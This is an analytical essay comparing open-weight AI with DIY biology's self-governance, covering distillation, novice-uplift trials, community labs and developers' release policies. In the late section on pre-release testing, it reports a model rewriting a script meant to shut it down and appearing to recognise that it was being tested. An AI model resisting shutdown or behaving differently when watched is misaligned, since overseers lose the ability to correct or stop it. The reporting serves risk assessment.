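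Distillation favors followers more heavily. A developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, giving it abilities that the stronger model's developer paid to create. This can take fairly little data. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models, which Ho estimates took around 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

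The results for R1 show both how much distillation can pass on and where it falls short:

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 72% |
| Distilled, 32 billion weights | 73% | 62% |
| Distilled, 7 billion weights | 56% | 49% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion weights | 29% | 34% |

The 32-billion-weight version fits on a gaming graphics card and keeps most of R1's score on both tests, while the smallest version loses more than half. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use.

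Ho tentatively concludes that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several-fold but probably doesn't eliminate it. Ho calls the evidence patchy, and much of it comes from a few benchmarks. The conclusion does fit the measured lag, which has stayed at a few months instead of disappearing. Some lag is to be expected, because a follower can't learn from the leader's model until that model exists.

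### The choice to publish

Leading AI companies could make distillation harder by limiting who may use their best models, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. Governments could also restrict distillation. Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) reports that American AI companies want Washington to regulate its use by Chinese developers.

The lag also depends on whether capable developers keep publishing weights, and several have changed their minds. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in July 2024. Ho reports that by April 2026 Meta was expected to keep its next model closed, and that it then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success.

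When Ho wrote, Alibaba had shown signs of closing its models. But in the summer of 2026 it announced that its next big Qwen model would be open-weight, which Interconnects, a newsletter and podcast on AI, called a big change. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had just given a speech committing to openness as a strategy.

These decisions depend on business plans, government policy and the views of a few executives, so a trend line through past lags can't predict them. If the main Chinese developers stopped publishing, the lag behind the frontier could grow from months to years even if training kept getting cheaper at the same rate. This couldn't have happened with recombinant DNA once thousands of people had learned to clone genes, because no small group of suppliers could have withheld the next advance from all of them.

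The computing gap could also widen. Ho thinks export controls and limited domestic chip production make it unlikely that Chinese developers will catch up within two or three years. The leading developers may pull further ahead by using their own best models for research. But Chinese companies can rent processors abroad, and China may eventually make enough of its own. The lag is four to seven months in 2026, and there is no technical reason it must stay that short.

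### Can practical skill slow amateurs down?

In biology, a method can be public for years before a beginner can use it. One common explanation is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. An experienced biologist may see at a glance that a cell culture is unhealthy but be unable to say exactly how they know.

Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that assessments of AI and biological risk neglect this barrier. Olvera writes that people learn laboratory skills through hands-on mentoring, and that delicate procedures rely on muscle memory and the senses, which a model can't acquire by reading. Gene cloning fits this view, since it took years to spread from biology graduates to beginners even though the published papers were available throughout.

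But the barrier may be weakening. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has partly eroded tacit knowledge. A video, for example, can show a hand movement that written instructions leave out.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) raise a stronger objection in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written with colleagues at SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. They say that "tacit knowledge" has become an umbrella term for any skill an experiment requires, including basic ones, and they warn against relying on inexperience to prevent misuse. With about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they are well placed to judge which skills are hard, but experts can easily underestimate how difficult a task is for a beginner.

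Test results have also weakened the assumption that AI can't have tacit knowledge. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the experts who took SecureBio's test of practical troubleshooting in virology. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, SecureBio's Jasper Götting suggests that people may call some knowledge tacit only because nobody can keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them, while a language model can.

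### Trials with novices

A model's high score on troubleshooting questions doesn't show that a beginner can do the work with its help. Researchers ran a trial to test this directly because of that uncertainty, according to one of them writing for METR (2026).

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through a series of laboratory tasks without human guidance. The researchers who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

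| Group | Participants | Completed the core tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI and internet | 77 | 4 (5.2%) |
| Internet only | 76 | 5 (6.6%) |

Chance could easily produce a difference this size. Because so few people finished, the trial also can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. At the top of that range, about 17% of the AI group would have finished, so most beginners would still have failed. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a later analysis, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the interval again included the possibility of no effect.

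Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. That fits Revill and Jefferson's argument that ordinary communications technology had already removed part of the barrier.

AI helped far more when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology tasks that needed no laboratory. Novices with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that included an expert comparison. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which suggests that the novices didn't know how to get the best answers from them.

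*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that a lack of physical skill, which the two studies together suggest was the obstacle, was only part of the explanation. Researchers from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models in Hong and colleagues' trial. The models had often given wrong advice, so some participants failed for reasons unrelated to physical skill. Models from 2026 avoided several of these mistakes.

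Better advice would probably raise the success rate, but only another laboratory trial could show by how much. Hong and colleagues' result is good evidence that the AI of mid-2025 did not make most beginners competent within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

The trial also supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a hobbyist would have to find or build. But nine of the 153 novices did complete the core tasks, five of them without any AI. The need for practical skill delays most amateurs much more than it does the most capable few.

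### Where the comparisons break down

Recombinant DNA and personal computing let amateurs make new things. Someone who learned to clone one gene could clone another and teach a friend, and an Altair owner could write new programs. A person who downloads a model can use and adapt it, but still depends on a developer for the next one. Amateurs have therefore gained access to AI faster than to the earlier technologies, but the ability to create models has hardly spread to them.

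Skill is a smaller barrier for AI than it was for biotechnology and computing, because a capable model can supply skill that its user lacks. The Altair didn't help its owners program it, and lab equipment doesn't help amateur biologists work out why an experiment failed. A capable model can write the program its user needs, find the error in it and explain how to install it. GLM-5.3 can build a working cyberattack on its own, so anyone who copies the model's file also gets that ability. The time between the first amateur using a capability and ordinary amateurs using it was long for both earlier technologies, but it could become very short for work done on a computer.

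Physical work is a harder case, but models are improving at some of what it requires. Epoch AI tests whether models can reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 tasks in interpreting raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images and failed experiments that are common in everyday lab work. A model that can identify what went wrong from a beginner's results would do part of a mentor's job.

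Robots could take over some of the manual lab work. *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026) describes laboratories where AI-powered machines are meant to do the most laborious tasks. Transformer reported in early 2026 that many procedures were still too complex to automate fully. These laboratories belong to companies, which can check customers' identities and refuse orders, so an amateur who relied on such a laboratory would be easier to supervise than an amateur working at home.

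AI could in this way shorten the lag of biotechnology itself, so a technique invented now may reach amateurs sooner than CRISPR did.

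## How did DIY biologists govern themselves, and did it work?

DIY biologists governed themselves mainly through community labs, which decided who could join, what they could work on and what they could bring in. Codes of ethics, expert advice and contact with the FBI supported those decisions. Nobody has publicly traced a serious accident or attack to the movement. The system worked well for people who did simple, low-risk experiments in shared labs. It had little control over people who worked alone or sold kits, and it has never been tested with large numbers of amateurs capable of dangerous work.

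### Two codes of ethics

DIYbio.org, the association that grew out of the 2008 pub meeting in Cambridge, organised two congresses in 2011. Its page *Codes* records that people from Denmark, England, France, Germany and Ireland met in May at the London School of Economics. In July, members of six American groups met in San Francisco. Each congress drafted its own code, and DIYbio.org's *Code of Ethics* prints both.

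| | Principles |
|---|---|
| In both codes | Transparency, safety, open access, education, peaceful purposes |
| Only in the North American code | Environment, tinkering |
| Only in the European code | Modesty, community, respect, responsibility, accountability |

The European code has more on how practitioners should treat other people, including listening to concerns, admitting what they don't know and answering for their actions. The North American code has no equivalent, but it defends tinkering as a route to insight and innovation. The Europeans also wrote that biotechnology "must" only be used for peaceful purposes, while the North Americans wrote "should".

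The safety principle in both codes is just "Adopt safe practices," and neither code explains what those practices are. Neither sets a penalty or names anyone to investigate a breach, and people could call themselves DIY biologists without signing anything. DIYbio.org describes the codes as aspirational and notes that nobody has formally revised them since 2011. They therefore predate CRISPR gene editing and the kits for doing it at home.

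### How a community lab screens a project

Rules were easier to enforce inside a community lab, because its directors could turn people away. According to *Seven Myths and Realities about Do-It-Yourself Biology* (Grushkin, Kuiken and Millet, 2013), the directors of Genspace, a community lab in Brooklyn, assessed each new member and that person's project for safety. If they lacked the expertise to judge a project, they consulted a safety committee of university professors and biosafety officers. In most community labs, the directors also had to approve the chemicals and biological materials that members bought, brought in or took away.

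Genspace followed the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA by choice. It recruited its outside advisers in December 2011. Kuiken writes in *DIYbio* that the advisers checked that the lab followed the guidelines and helped it avoid hazardous chemicals.

BioCurious, in Silicon Valley, wrote down more of its procedures. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* reports that everyone who worked with biological materials there, including people with biology degrees, had to attend a safety orientation. The lab kept a list of approved organisms. Members who wanted to use others had to apply to a safety committee, which could approve the experiment, change it or reject it. A member would have had little trouble making a harmless laboratory bacterium glow, but would have had to apply to the committee to study a bacterium from a hospital patient.

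Most community labs operated at Biosafety Level 1, the lowest of four levels, which covers organisms that don't normally make healthy people ill. They also banned work on animals. These limits settled many questions in advance. For example, committees didn't need to weigh experiments on dangerous viruses because the labs didn't allow such viruses. The labs also lacked the equipment to contain dangerous pathogens, so anyone who smuggled one in would have been the first person at risk.

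Volunteers had to enforce all this, and they didn't always agree. The anthropologist Michael Scroggins spent two years doing fieldwork at BioCurious, where none of the founders had worked in an academic laboratory. In *This Is a New Thing in the World* (2017), he contrasts it with Genspace, where the professional scientists who founded the lab policed it closely. One dispute at BioCurious was about people drinking from labware, and Scroggins treats safety there partly as something that members and directors invoked to claim authority. Even when a rule was written down, members still argued over what it required and who could insist on it.

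### Advice, training and a student competition

A small lab could not keep an expert on every organism, and a hobbyist at home had no safety officer. In January 2013 DIYbio.org and the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, launched a free service called Ask a Biosafety Expert. Members of the American Biological Safety Association, a professional body, answered questions from anyone. The service ran for several years before closing, according to DIYbio.org's page *Safety*. It was one of the few parts of the system that could help people working at home, but they had to know enough to ask.

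Later guidance was more detailed. In 2019 the safety association helped run a three-day training camp for people from community labs, with a grant from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. The same grant supported a biosafety handbook of about 250 pages, released in October 2020. The handbook and the labs' own rules supplied much of the detail on how to "adopt safe practices" that the codes lacked. But outside money paid for most of this work, and the people who wrote the guidance had no way to check whether labs followed it.

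The strictest rules applied to iGEM, the International Genetically Engineered Machine competition, in which student teams design and build organisms with new functions. As *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* explains, iGEM requires a review of each team's materials and planned experiments. A safety and security committee examines any concerns, and a commercial partner screens for hazards.

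iGEM is not strictly DIY biology, because most teams belong to universities or schools. It did influence the movement, however. Mac Cowell, who co-founded DIYbio.org, had worked for the competition, and Genspace provided lab space and advice for a student team in 2011. iGEM could also enforce its rules in a way that DIYbio.org could not, since a team that broke them risked losing its place in the competition.

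### Who the practitioners were

Newspapers in the early 2010s often imagined DIY biologists as loners who might create a deadly virus. Grushkin and colleagues ran the first survey of the movement, for the Wilson Center, to find out who its members were. Between January and March 2013 they received 359 replies to an online questionnaire, from about one in ten of the 3,000 to 4,000 people they estimated were in the community. Of the respondents, 82% lived in the United States.

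| Finding | Share of people who answered the question |
|---|---|
| Had at least a college degree | 83% |
| Worked in a community lab | 46% |
| Worked in a hackerspace (a shared workshop, usually for electronics) | 35% |
| Worked in a university, company or government lab | 28% |
| Worked at home | 26% |
| Worked only at home | 8% |
| Had genetically engineered bacteria or yeast in the past two years | 45% |
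| Had synthesised a gene in the past two years | 13% |
| Had worked at Biosafety Level 2 in the past two years | 6% |

The workplace categories overlap because 38% of respondents used more than one. The Level 2 work, which calls for more precautions, mostly involved human cells that don't cause disease themselves but can carry human viruses. Grushkin and colleagues compared respondents' skills to computing, saying it was as if few had ever written a program and fewer than half had installed one that somebody else wrote.

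Respondents were less hostile to regulation than outsiders assumed. Three-quarters opposed additional government oversight at the time, but 43% thought there should be some in the future. One suggested new rules if it became possible to synthesise the poliovirus genome at home. On a five-point scale from complete privacy to complete transparency, 73% chose one of the two most transparent answers.

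The survey is good evidence only about the organised part of the movement. Grushkin and colleagues recruited people through the DIYbio.org message board, online forums and community leaders, so they were likely to miss anyone who avoided these channels. People with something to hide also had little reason to respond. Even if the sample was representative, the 8% who worked only at home would amount to 240 to 320 people across the community, and the true number was probably higher. Grushkin had co-founded Genspace, and Jason Bobe of DIYbio.org contributed to the questions, so both had a stake in the movement's reputation.

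A later survey supports the finding on education. *Make your own laboratory* cites a 2021 community survey in which 76% of respondents had or were studying for a degree in the natural sciences. Brookings' *Do-it-yourself biology shows safety risks of an open innovation movement* (2017) instead asserts that most DIY biologists have little or no formal training. Its count of nearly 30,000 people at more than 50 American spaces includes "followers" as well as people who do experiments. Both descriptions may be true if a trained core does most of the laboratory work and a much larger group attends classes and talks.

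### The FBI's neighbourhood watch

The FBI began to court DIY biologists because it feared that terrorists might use their labs or skills. Each of its 56 field offices has at least one agent who specialises in weapons of mass destruction, and these agents introduced themselves to local amateurs as well as to universities and companies. In 2011 and 2012 the bureau also brought prominent DIY biologists together for conferences lasting several days.

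Edward You, who worked on this outreach at FBI headquarters, explains the strategy in *A View from the CT Foxhole*, a Combating Terrorism Center interview from around 2017. He wanted the labs to form a "neighborhood watch" because their own members were best placed to notice something suspicious. He also thought the government could not predict where biology was going without help from the people doing it.

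Some labs had good reason to welcome this. In 2004 the FBI investigated Steven Kurtz, an artist who kept laboratory equipment and bacteria at home, as a possible bioterrorist. *The Worry of Biohacking* (Zimmer, 2009) describes the equipment as a DNA-copying machine and the bacteria as harmless soil organisms. Prosecutors eventually charged Kurtz with mail and wire fraud, and a judge dismissed the case in 2008. A lab that already knew its local FBI agent could hope for a calmer response if a neighbour reported strange equipment.

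The conferences also appealed to DIY biologists because the movement had no rich sponsor, and the FBI paid for people to travel to the 2012 meeting, which BioCurious hosted. Scroggins argues that the bureau helped DIY biology spread in this way, while the amateurs taught agents about their work.

Critics objected, with some reason, that the outreach turned members into informants. In the same interview, You spoke of building a "network of sentinels" and urged scientists to report odd inquiries, suspicious orders and people who seemed to be radicalising. In *DIYbio and the “New FBI”*, Scroggins recalls agents at the 2012 meeting explaining that the old FBI broke down doors, while the new one gathered and classified information. People who joined a lab to learn biology had not necessarily agreed to help the FBI do that. Those who distrusted the police might also have stayed at home, where nobody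 else could check their work.

The FBI had reportedly identified no threats from DIY labs, so its outreach had no publicly known success in stopping one. The outreach did give agents early information about new technology and made false alarms easier to settle. DIYbio.org credits the amateurs' code of ethics to a project with the Wilson Center, funded by the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, rather than to the FBI's outreach. The good relations between the FBI and the amateurs were never tested much. Megan Palmer, a biosecurity researcher, told Motherboard, a technology news site, that they had yet to face a "triggering event", such as an outbreak that people blamed on biologists.

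### Stricter law in Germany and Britain

The United States has no law specifically for DIY biology, so American labs had considerable freedom to write their own rules. Germany allows genetic engineering only in registered or licensed facilities. Someone who modifies bacteria in a kitchen there can face a fine of up to €50,000, even if the same experiment would be legal in an American one. In Britain, anyone planning to genetically modify an organism must notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. *Safe-by-Design*, a 2017 article, notes that open labs typically need the same permissions as ordinary labs for the same activity.

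Officials do not necessarily enforce such rules closely. *Make your own laboratory* describes the HSE as fairly hands-off, though it gives DIY biologists someone to contact. German state agencies oversee laboratories, but they are used to dealing with institutions, and amateurs can struggle to find the right official. Canada is more permissive, and its public health agency hosted national meetings of DIY biologists in 2016 and 2020. The meetings gave Canadian labs some of the official contact that American labs had with the FBI, but with an agency that doesn't investigate crimes.

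The study behind this comparison also found that Canadians talked freely about their home labs, while some people in Germany and Britain avoided the subject. That fits the common argument that strict rules drive amateurs underground. But the evidence is weak, because the study is based on 23 interviews with fairly well-connected people, and those who avoided the subject may not have had home labs.

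British DIY biology peaked around 2016 or 2017, and several labs have since closed. Some critics link the decline to the notification rules, but the rule they cite dates from 2014, before the peak, and British groups lost members after COVID-19 arrived. Money and the pandemic are at least as likely to have caused the decline. The countries' safety records don't show which approach works better, since none of the countries has had a known serious accident from DIY biology.

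### Kits and a public self-injection

A community lab can question its members, but a mail-order company may know only a customer's name and address. The Odin, an American company, sold the public CRISPR kits that let beginners edit harmless bacteria. Its founder, Josiah Zayner, had a doctorate in biophysics and had been a research fellow at NASA. Customers didn't need to join a lab or accept a code of ethics.

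The kits had problems with quality control as well as supervision. In 2017 German authorities reported that official testing had found bacteria that can cause disease in some kits from The Odin, including strains resistant to antibiotics. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control judged the risk to healthy users low. A lab director who approved a kit based on its label would not have noticed the problem either.

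In October 2017 Zayner went much further than the kits' instructions. At a conference in San Francisco, Zayner injected a homemade CRISPR treatment into one arm to try to change a gene that limits muscle growth. No evidence has emerged that it affected the muscle, but the video attracted wide attention. Many other DIY biologists criticised the stunt, but they had no licence or lab membership to revoke. The following year, Zayner told The Atlantic of a fear that somebody would eventually get hurt.

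The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, responded within weeks. In November 2017 it warned that selling gene-therapy products or kits for people to use on themselves was illegal. California followed in 2019 with a law that requires anyone selling a gene-therapy kit in the state to declare, on the website and the package, that the kit is not for self-administration.

Neither measure stopped companies from selling kits for experiments on bacteria, and buyers can ignore a label. But the measures did discourage companies from marketing kits as treatments, which was arguably the greater danger. *Regulating genetic biohacking* (Zettler, Guerrini and Sherkow, 2019) warned that patients might give up effective treatments in the hope of cheaper, unproven ones. That harm depends on what sellers promise, so rules for sellers can reduce it even when nobody can supervise the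 buyers.

An earlier case had shown the same weakness. In June 2013 a Californian group raised almost $500,000 on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter to create a glowing plant, and offered seeds to more than 6,000 backers. Grushkin and colleagues pointed out that the group's planned method would keep the plants outside federal oversight. Kickstarter then banned genetically modified organisms as rewards for future projects. Neither community norms nor the law had stopped the group from releasing the plants, but technical difficulty did, and the group gave up in 2017 without delivering any.

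### Homemade vaccines during COVID-19

The pandemic was the movement's hardest test because thousands of people suddenly wanted to work on the same dangerous disease. Many gathered on Just One Giant Lab (JOGL), an online platform founded by three experienced DIY biologists. By late March 2020 its forum had nearly 2,000 registered users, and anyone could propose a project. Some early proposals involved collecting samples that might have brought the virus into community labs.

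JOGL's chief executive, Thomas Landrain, proposed a biosafety board on 11 March. By early April it had ten members and had published 15 pages of guidelines. These barred tests on people or animals without proper approval, and barred projects from offering diagnostic tests to the public. The board could act quickly because most of its members already knew each other and could draw on a draft of the handbook for community labs.

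Members disagreed over whether the board should be able to block a project, and most preferred only to advise. Some doubted that the community would accept their authority, and others worried that they would be liable if a project they had approved hurt someone. JOGL kept the power to exclude people from the platform, but breaking the guidelines was not in itself grounds for exclusion.

Later in 2020 a group called RaDVaC asked about joining. Its members had designed a vaccine, taken it themselves and published instructions for others to do the same. The board was no longer active, so nobody formally reviewed the proposal. JOGL's leaders and two former board members held a video call with the group, which then disappeared from the platform. Participants later gave different accounts of whether JOGL had rejected the group outright. Two of them said the ban on self-testing had made it easier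 to refuse.

JOGL could deny RaDVaC its platform and approval, but the instructions remained on RaDVaC's own website. The guidelines also seem to have had little effect on laboratory work. Nine of the 12 project leaders whom researchers interviewed knew about the guidelines. Eight of those nine had received a small grant from JOGL, which required applicants to tick a box agreeing to follow them. None mentioned using the guidelines, mostly because their projects never got far enough or because they already knew how to work safely. Still, the grants gave JOGL a way to draw people's attention to its guidelines, which the 2011 codes never had.

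### How much credit do the norms deserve?

The movement's safety record is real but less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose that serious accidents happen at random, at an average rate of r a year. The probability of having none in t years is:

P(no accidents) = e^(−rt)

The movement was about 18 years old in 2026. If serious accidents happened once every six years on average, the chance of having none in that time would be e^(−3), or about 5%. The clean record therefore makes a rate that high unlikely, but it is quite consistent with one accident every 20 years. The calculation assumes that every serious accident would have become public and that the rate stayed constant, although the community grew.

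DIY biologists' limited capabilities may explain much of their safety record. Few respondents in 2013 could have made anything dangerous, and *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* notes that amateurs struggled even with rudimentary experiments. A community that can't do much harm will look safe whether or not its rules work. Grushkin and colleagues recognised that amateurs could become more capable, and advised policymakers to look only five to seven years ahead and to agree in advance on the developments that would justify more oversight. That period ended between 2018 and 2020, so we can't tell from the survey how safe the movement is now.

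There is more direct evidence that norms affected what people did. Labs kept to low-risk organisms, consulted outside experts and discussed their mistakes. Even a conference of self-described biohackers in Oakland had a session on preparing for accidents, according to KQED, a Californian public broadcaster. These habits probably prevented minor injuries and poor waste disposal. There is much less reason to think they prevented an attack, because no lab has reported turning away a would-be attacker.

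Professional science deserves some of the credit. Lisa Ikemoto, a law professor, argues in *DIY Bio* (2017) that the movement followed the values and norms of institutions while claiming to stand apart from them. Ikemoto meant this as a criticism, because it left DIY biology without a strong ethic of its own. But it helped with safety, because members who had trained in universities brought years of supervised practice, and newcomers learned from them.

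Not everyone in the movement wanted to copy institutions. *The Promissory Visions of DIYbio* discusses the *Biopunk Manifesto*, which the programmer Meredith Patterson presented in 2010. Patterson claimed a right to direct one's own research and rejected the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertain dangers justify preventive limits. She also asked biopunks to take responsibility for their research. A person could sincerely accept that responsibility and still disagree sharply with a safety committee about which risks were acceptable.

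Reviewers have disagreed about whether voluntary rules are enough. *Governing nonconventional genetic experimentation* (2023) concludes that the existing framework, which emphasizes self-regulation, appears adequate for now. It also quotes an earlier article by Landrain and colleagues, who wanted the movement to find a "binding" way to handle safety. Landrain later led JOGL, but its board chose to remain advisory rather than enforce rules.

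Lalitha Sundaram, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), defends the community's approach. CSER's *Biosafety in DIY‐bio laboratories* (2021), which summarises Sundaram's paper, argues that debates about regulation tend to ignore how much self-regulation and oversight already exist. Sundaram asks whether an unregulated activity must be unsafe, and whether official oversight necessarily makes practice safer. The second question has some basis in Germany and Britain, where amateurs had more legal duties but not always an official who knew how to deal with them.

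Critics argued in 2026 that the risk was nevertheless growing, because online courses, cheaper equipment and advice from AI models were weakening the barriers that kept amateurs from dangerous work, and community labs themselves were helping novices acquire skills. They expected biology to follow computing, where security once relied on a few trained operators and then had to cope with millions of untrained users. A garage has no safety officer and no procedure for reporting a spill. As an early sign of weaker norms, they pointed to people who inject unapproved peptides (small protein-like molecules) bought online, using dosing advice from internet forums.

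Sundaram's defenders could reply that these examples involve people other than DIY biologists. Someone who injects a purchased peptide is a customer in a badly regulated drug market and usually doesn't do biological experiments. The critics also cite an illegal home laboratory that authorities found in Las Vegas in 2026, but no public evidence connects it to the DIY biology movement. Strict rules aimed at community labs would not have reached either group and might have closed the places where amateurs learn to work safely.

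The critics reasonably reply that good behaviour inside community labs is weak evidence about the overall risk if the people who cause concern are outside them. Sundaram's argument is persuasive for people who join a lab, but it doesn't answer the critics' concern about those who never do. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how many capable people will work alone in future, which no survey of lab members can measure. The critics value community labs for education and research, and they don't propose specific rules to replace the present ones.

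### What made self-governance possible

Shared premises mattered most to self-governance. Biology needs equipment, storage and waste disposal, which were cheaper to share than to buy alone. Around 2013, membership of a community lab cost about $85 to $100 a month. People who joined to save money also accepted rules and worked beside others who could see what they were doing. The lab could penalize members by excluding them, because they would lose access to the equipment as well as the company.

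Experiments also used up physical supplies, so directors could inspect deliveries, and suppliers could refuse an order or limit what they sent to private homes. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the sequences customers request, which catches some people who never visit a lab. These checks were far from complete, but they gave several organisations a chance to notice a worrying project before it began.

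The movement was small enough that reputation mattered. In 2013 there were at least 14 community labs in Europe and North America, and their leaders could meet in one room. When JOGL needed a safety board in 2020, it found most of the members through personal contacts. People who ignored the norms risked losing the help of others they knew, though that risk mattered little to Zayner, who had a company and an audience.

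Amateurs also took years to learn techniques that professionals had used for decades, and a trained biologist could usually recognise the hazards. Nine years passed between the 2011 codes and the community's detailed handbook, and in that time a rule as vague as "adopt safe practices" did no obvious damage. A sudden advance that let beginners do dangerous experiments would have left no time for the community to learn gradually.

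Finally, the law covered some of the worst cases. In the United States, it is a crime for hobbyists and universities alike to possess certain dangerous pathogens without registration or to develop a biological weapon. The FDA could act against sellers of illegal treatments, and the Department of Agriculture required permits for some modified organisms. Community labs could therefore concentrate on training, waste and low-risk experiments, and leave people who had no intention of following a code to the police and regulators.

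## Can open-weight AI be governed by the people who make and use it?

The people who make and use open-weight AI can govern it only in part. A developer fully controls a model until it publishes the weights, and several developers have used that time to test their models or delay their release. After publication, hosting companies can make a model harder to find or run, but users have almost no way to restrain each other.

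Community labs could govern DIY biologists because they owned equipment that members didn't want to lose access to. An AI developer has similar power over customers of its online service because it can close their accounts, but it gives up that power over users of any model whose weights it publishes. Companies that rent out access to downloadable models have some of this power, although their customers can go elsewhere. Sites that only store the files have less, and hobbyists don't need each other's permission to run them.

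### Testing what strangers could do

A developer that publishes weights can't choose who will use them, so it needs to know what a capable wrongdoer could do with the model. OpenAI tested this in August 2025, before it published its open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how researchers trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the danger level at which its rules call for stronger safeguards. The retrained model may have been slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI says the results contributed to its decision to publish.

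This is a demanding test because it assumes that somebody will try to make the model dangerous. But it shows only what OpenAI's researchers managed with the methods of 2025. Years later, someone with better methods could make the same model more dangerous than they did.

Thinking Machines, an American company led by Mira Murati, ran a similar study before publishing its Inkling models in July 2026. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company also gave early access to four outside organisations, which tested for general misuse, harm to vulnerable users, dangerous scientific and cyber abilities, and signs that the model might evade control. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

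Even an unaltered model can behave worse once people download it, because the weights don't include the guardrails that developers put around their online services, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found that, in tests where a script was about to shut the model down, the model rewrote the script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. These percentages are uncertain because the model often seemed to recognise that it was in a test. Guardrails also raised the model's score for resisting deliberate attempts to get around its safety training by 18 to 47 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk.

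### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model works on tasks. This can't have been a complete surprise to Z.ai, since Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities.

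Z.ai used the two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, while selected security partners worked with it in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August.

Z.ai announced the length of the delay before it finished testing, which suggests that it had already decided to publish the model and was only deciding how. The delay gave a few defenders a head start, but two weeks is very little time for organisations to find and fix vulnerable software. OpenAI took about nine months to release GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and GPT-2 could do far less harm. The added safeguards didn't remove GLM-5.3's dangerous ability, since by October outside testers had used it to build working attacks on Firefox.

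GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had published in June. All of the improvement came from post-training. Another developer with enough money and expertise could therefore have tried to produce a similar model from weights that were already public, however long Z.ai held back its own version.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic-risk policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The policy requires separate approval for an online service and for downloadable weights, so DeepSeek may offer a model to customers without releasing its weights. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek will test every open-weight candidate without the guardrails of its online service and assign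 it a separate tier for each risk area.

Two comparisons determine the tier. One is with the strongest open-weight model in that risk area, and the other is with leading closed models.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passing the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis of how close the risk comes to DeepSeek's red lines; measures to reduce it; consideration of a phased release; approval by an ethics committee |
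| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | The same analysis, showing a documented safety margin; approval by the ethics committee |

A red line here is a level of risk DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the gap between that line and the risk that remains after DeepSeek takes precautions. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that the policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and doesn't commit DeepSeek to publishing its full analyses.

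One weakness of the tiers is that other developers can move the boundaries. By Z.ai's figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54% on the cyber benchmark ExploitBench, compared with 32% for Kimi K3 and 78% for the closed model Claude Fable 5. Suppose DeepSeek judged cyber risk by this test alone and had a model that scored 45%. With Kimi K3 as the strongest open-weight model, DeepSeek's model would be in L2 and need the committee's approval. Once Z.ai published GLM-5.3, the same model would fall to L1, although it would be no less dangerous.

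Releasing a model probably adds little risk if people can already download a stronger one that is just as easy to use. But a small model that runs on one gaming card may reach many more amateurs than a data-centre model with the same abilities. Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling's accessibility would make harmful abilities easier to use, while DeepSeek's tiers compare only ability.

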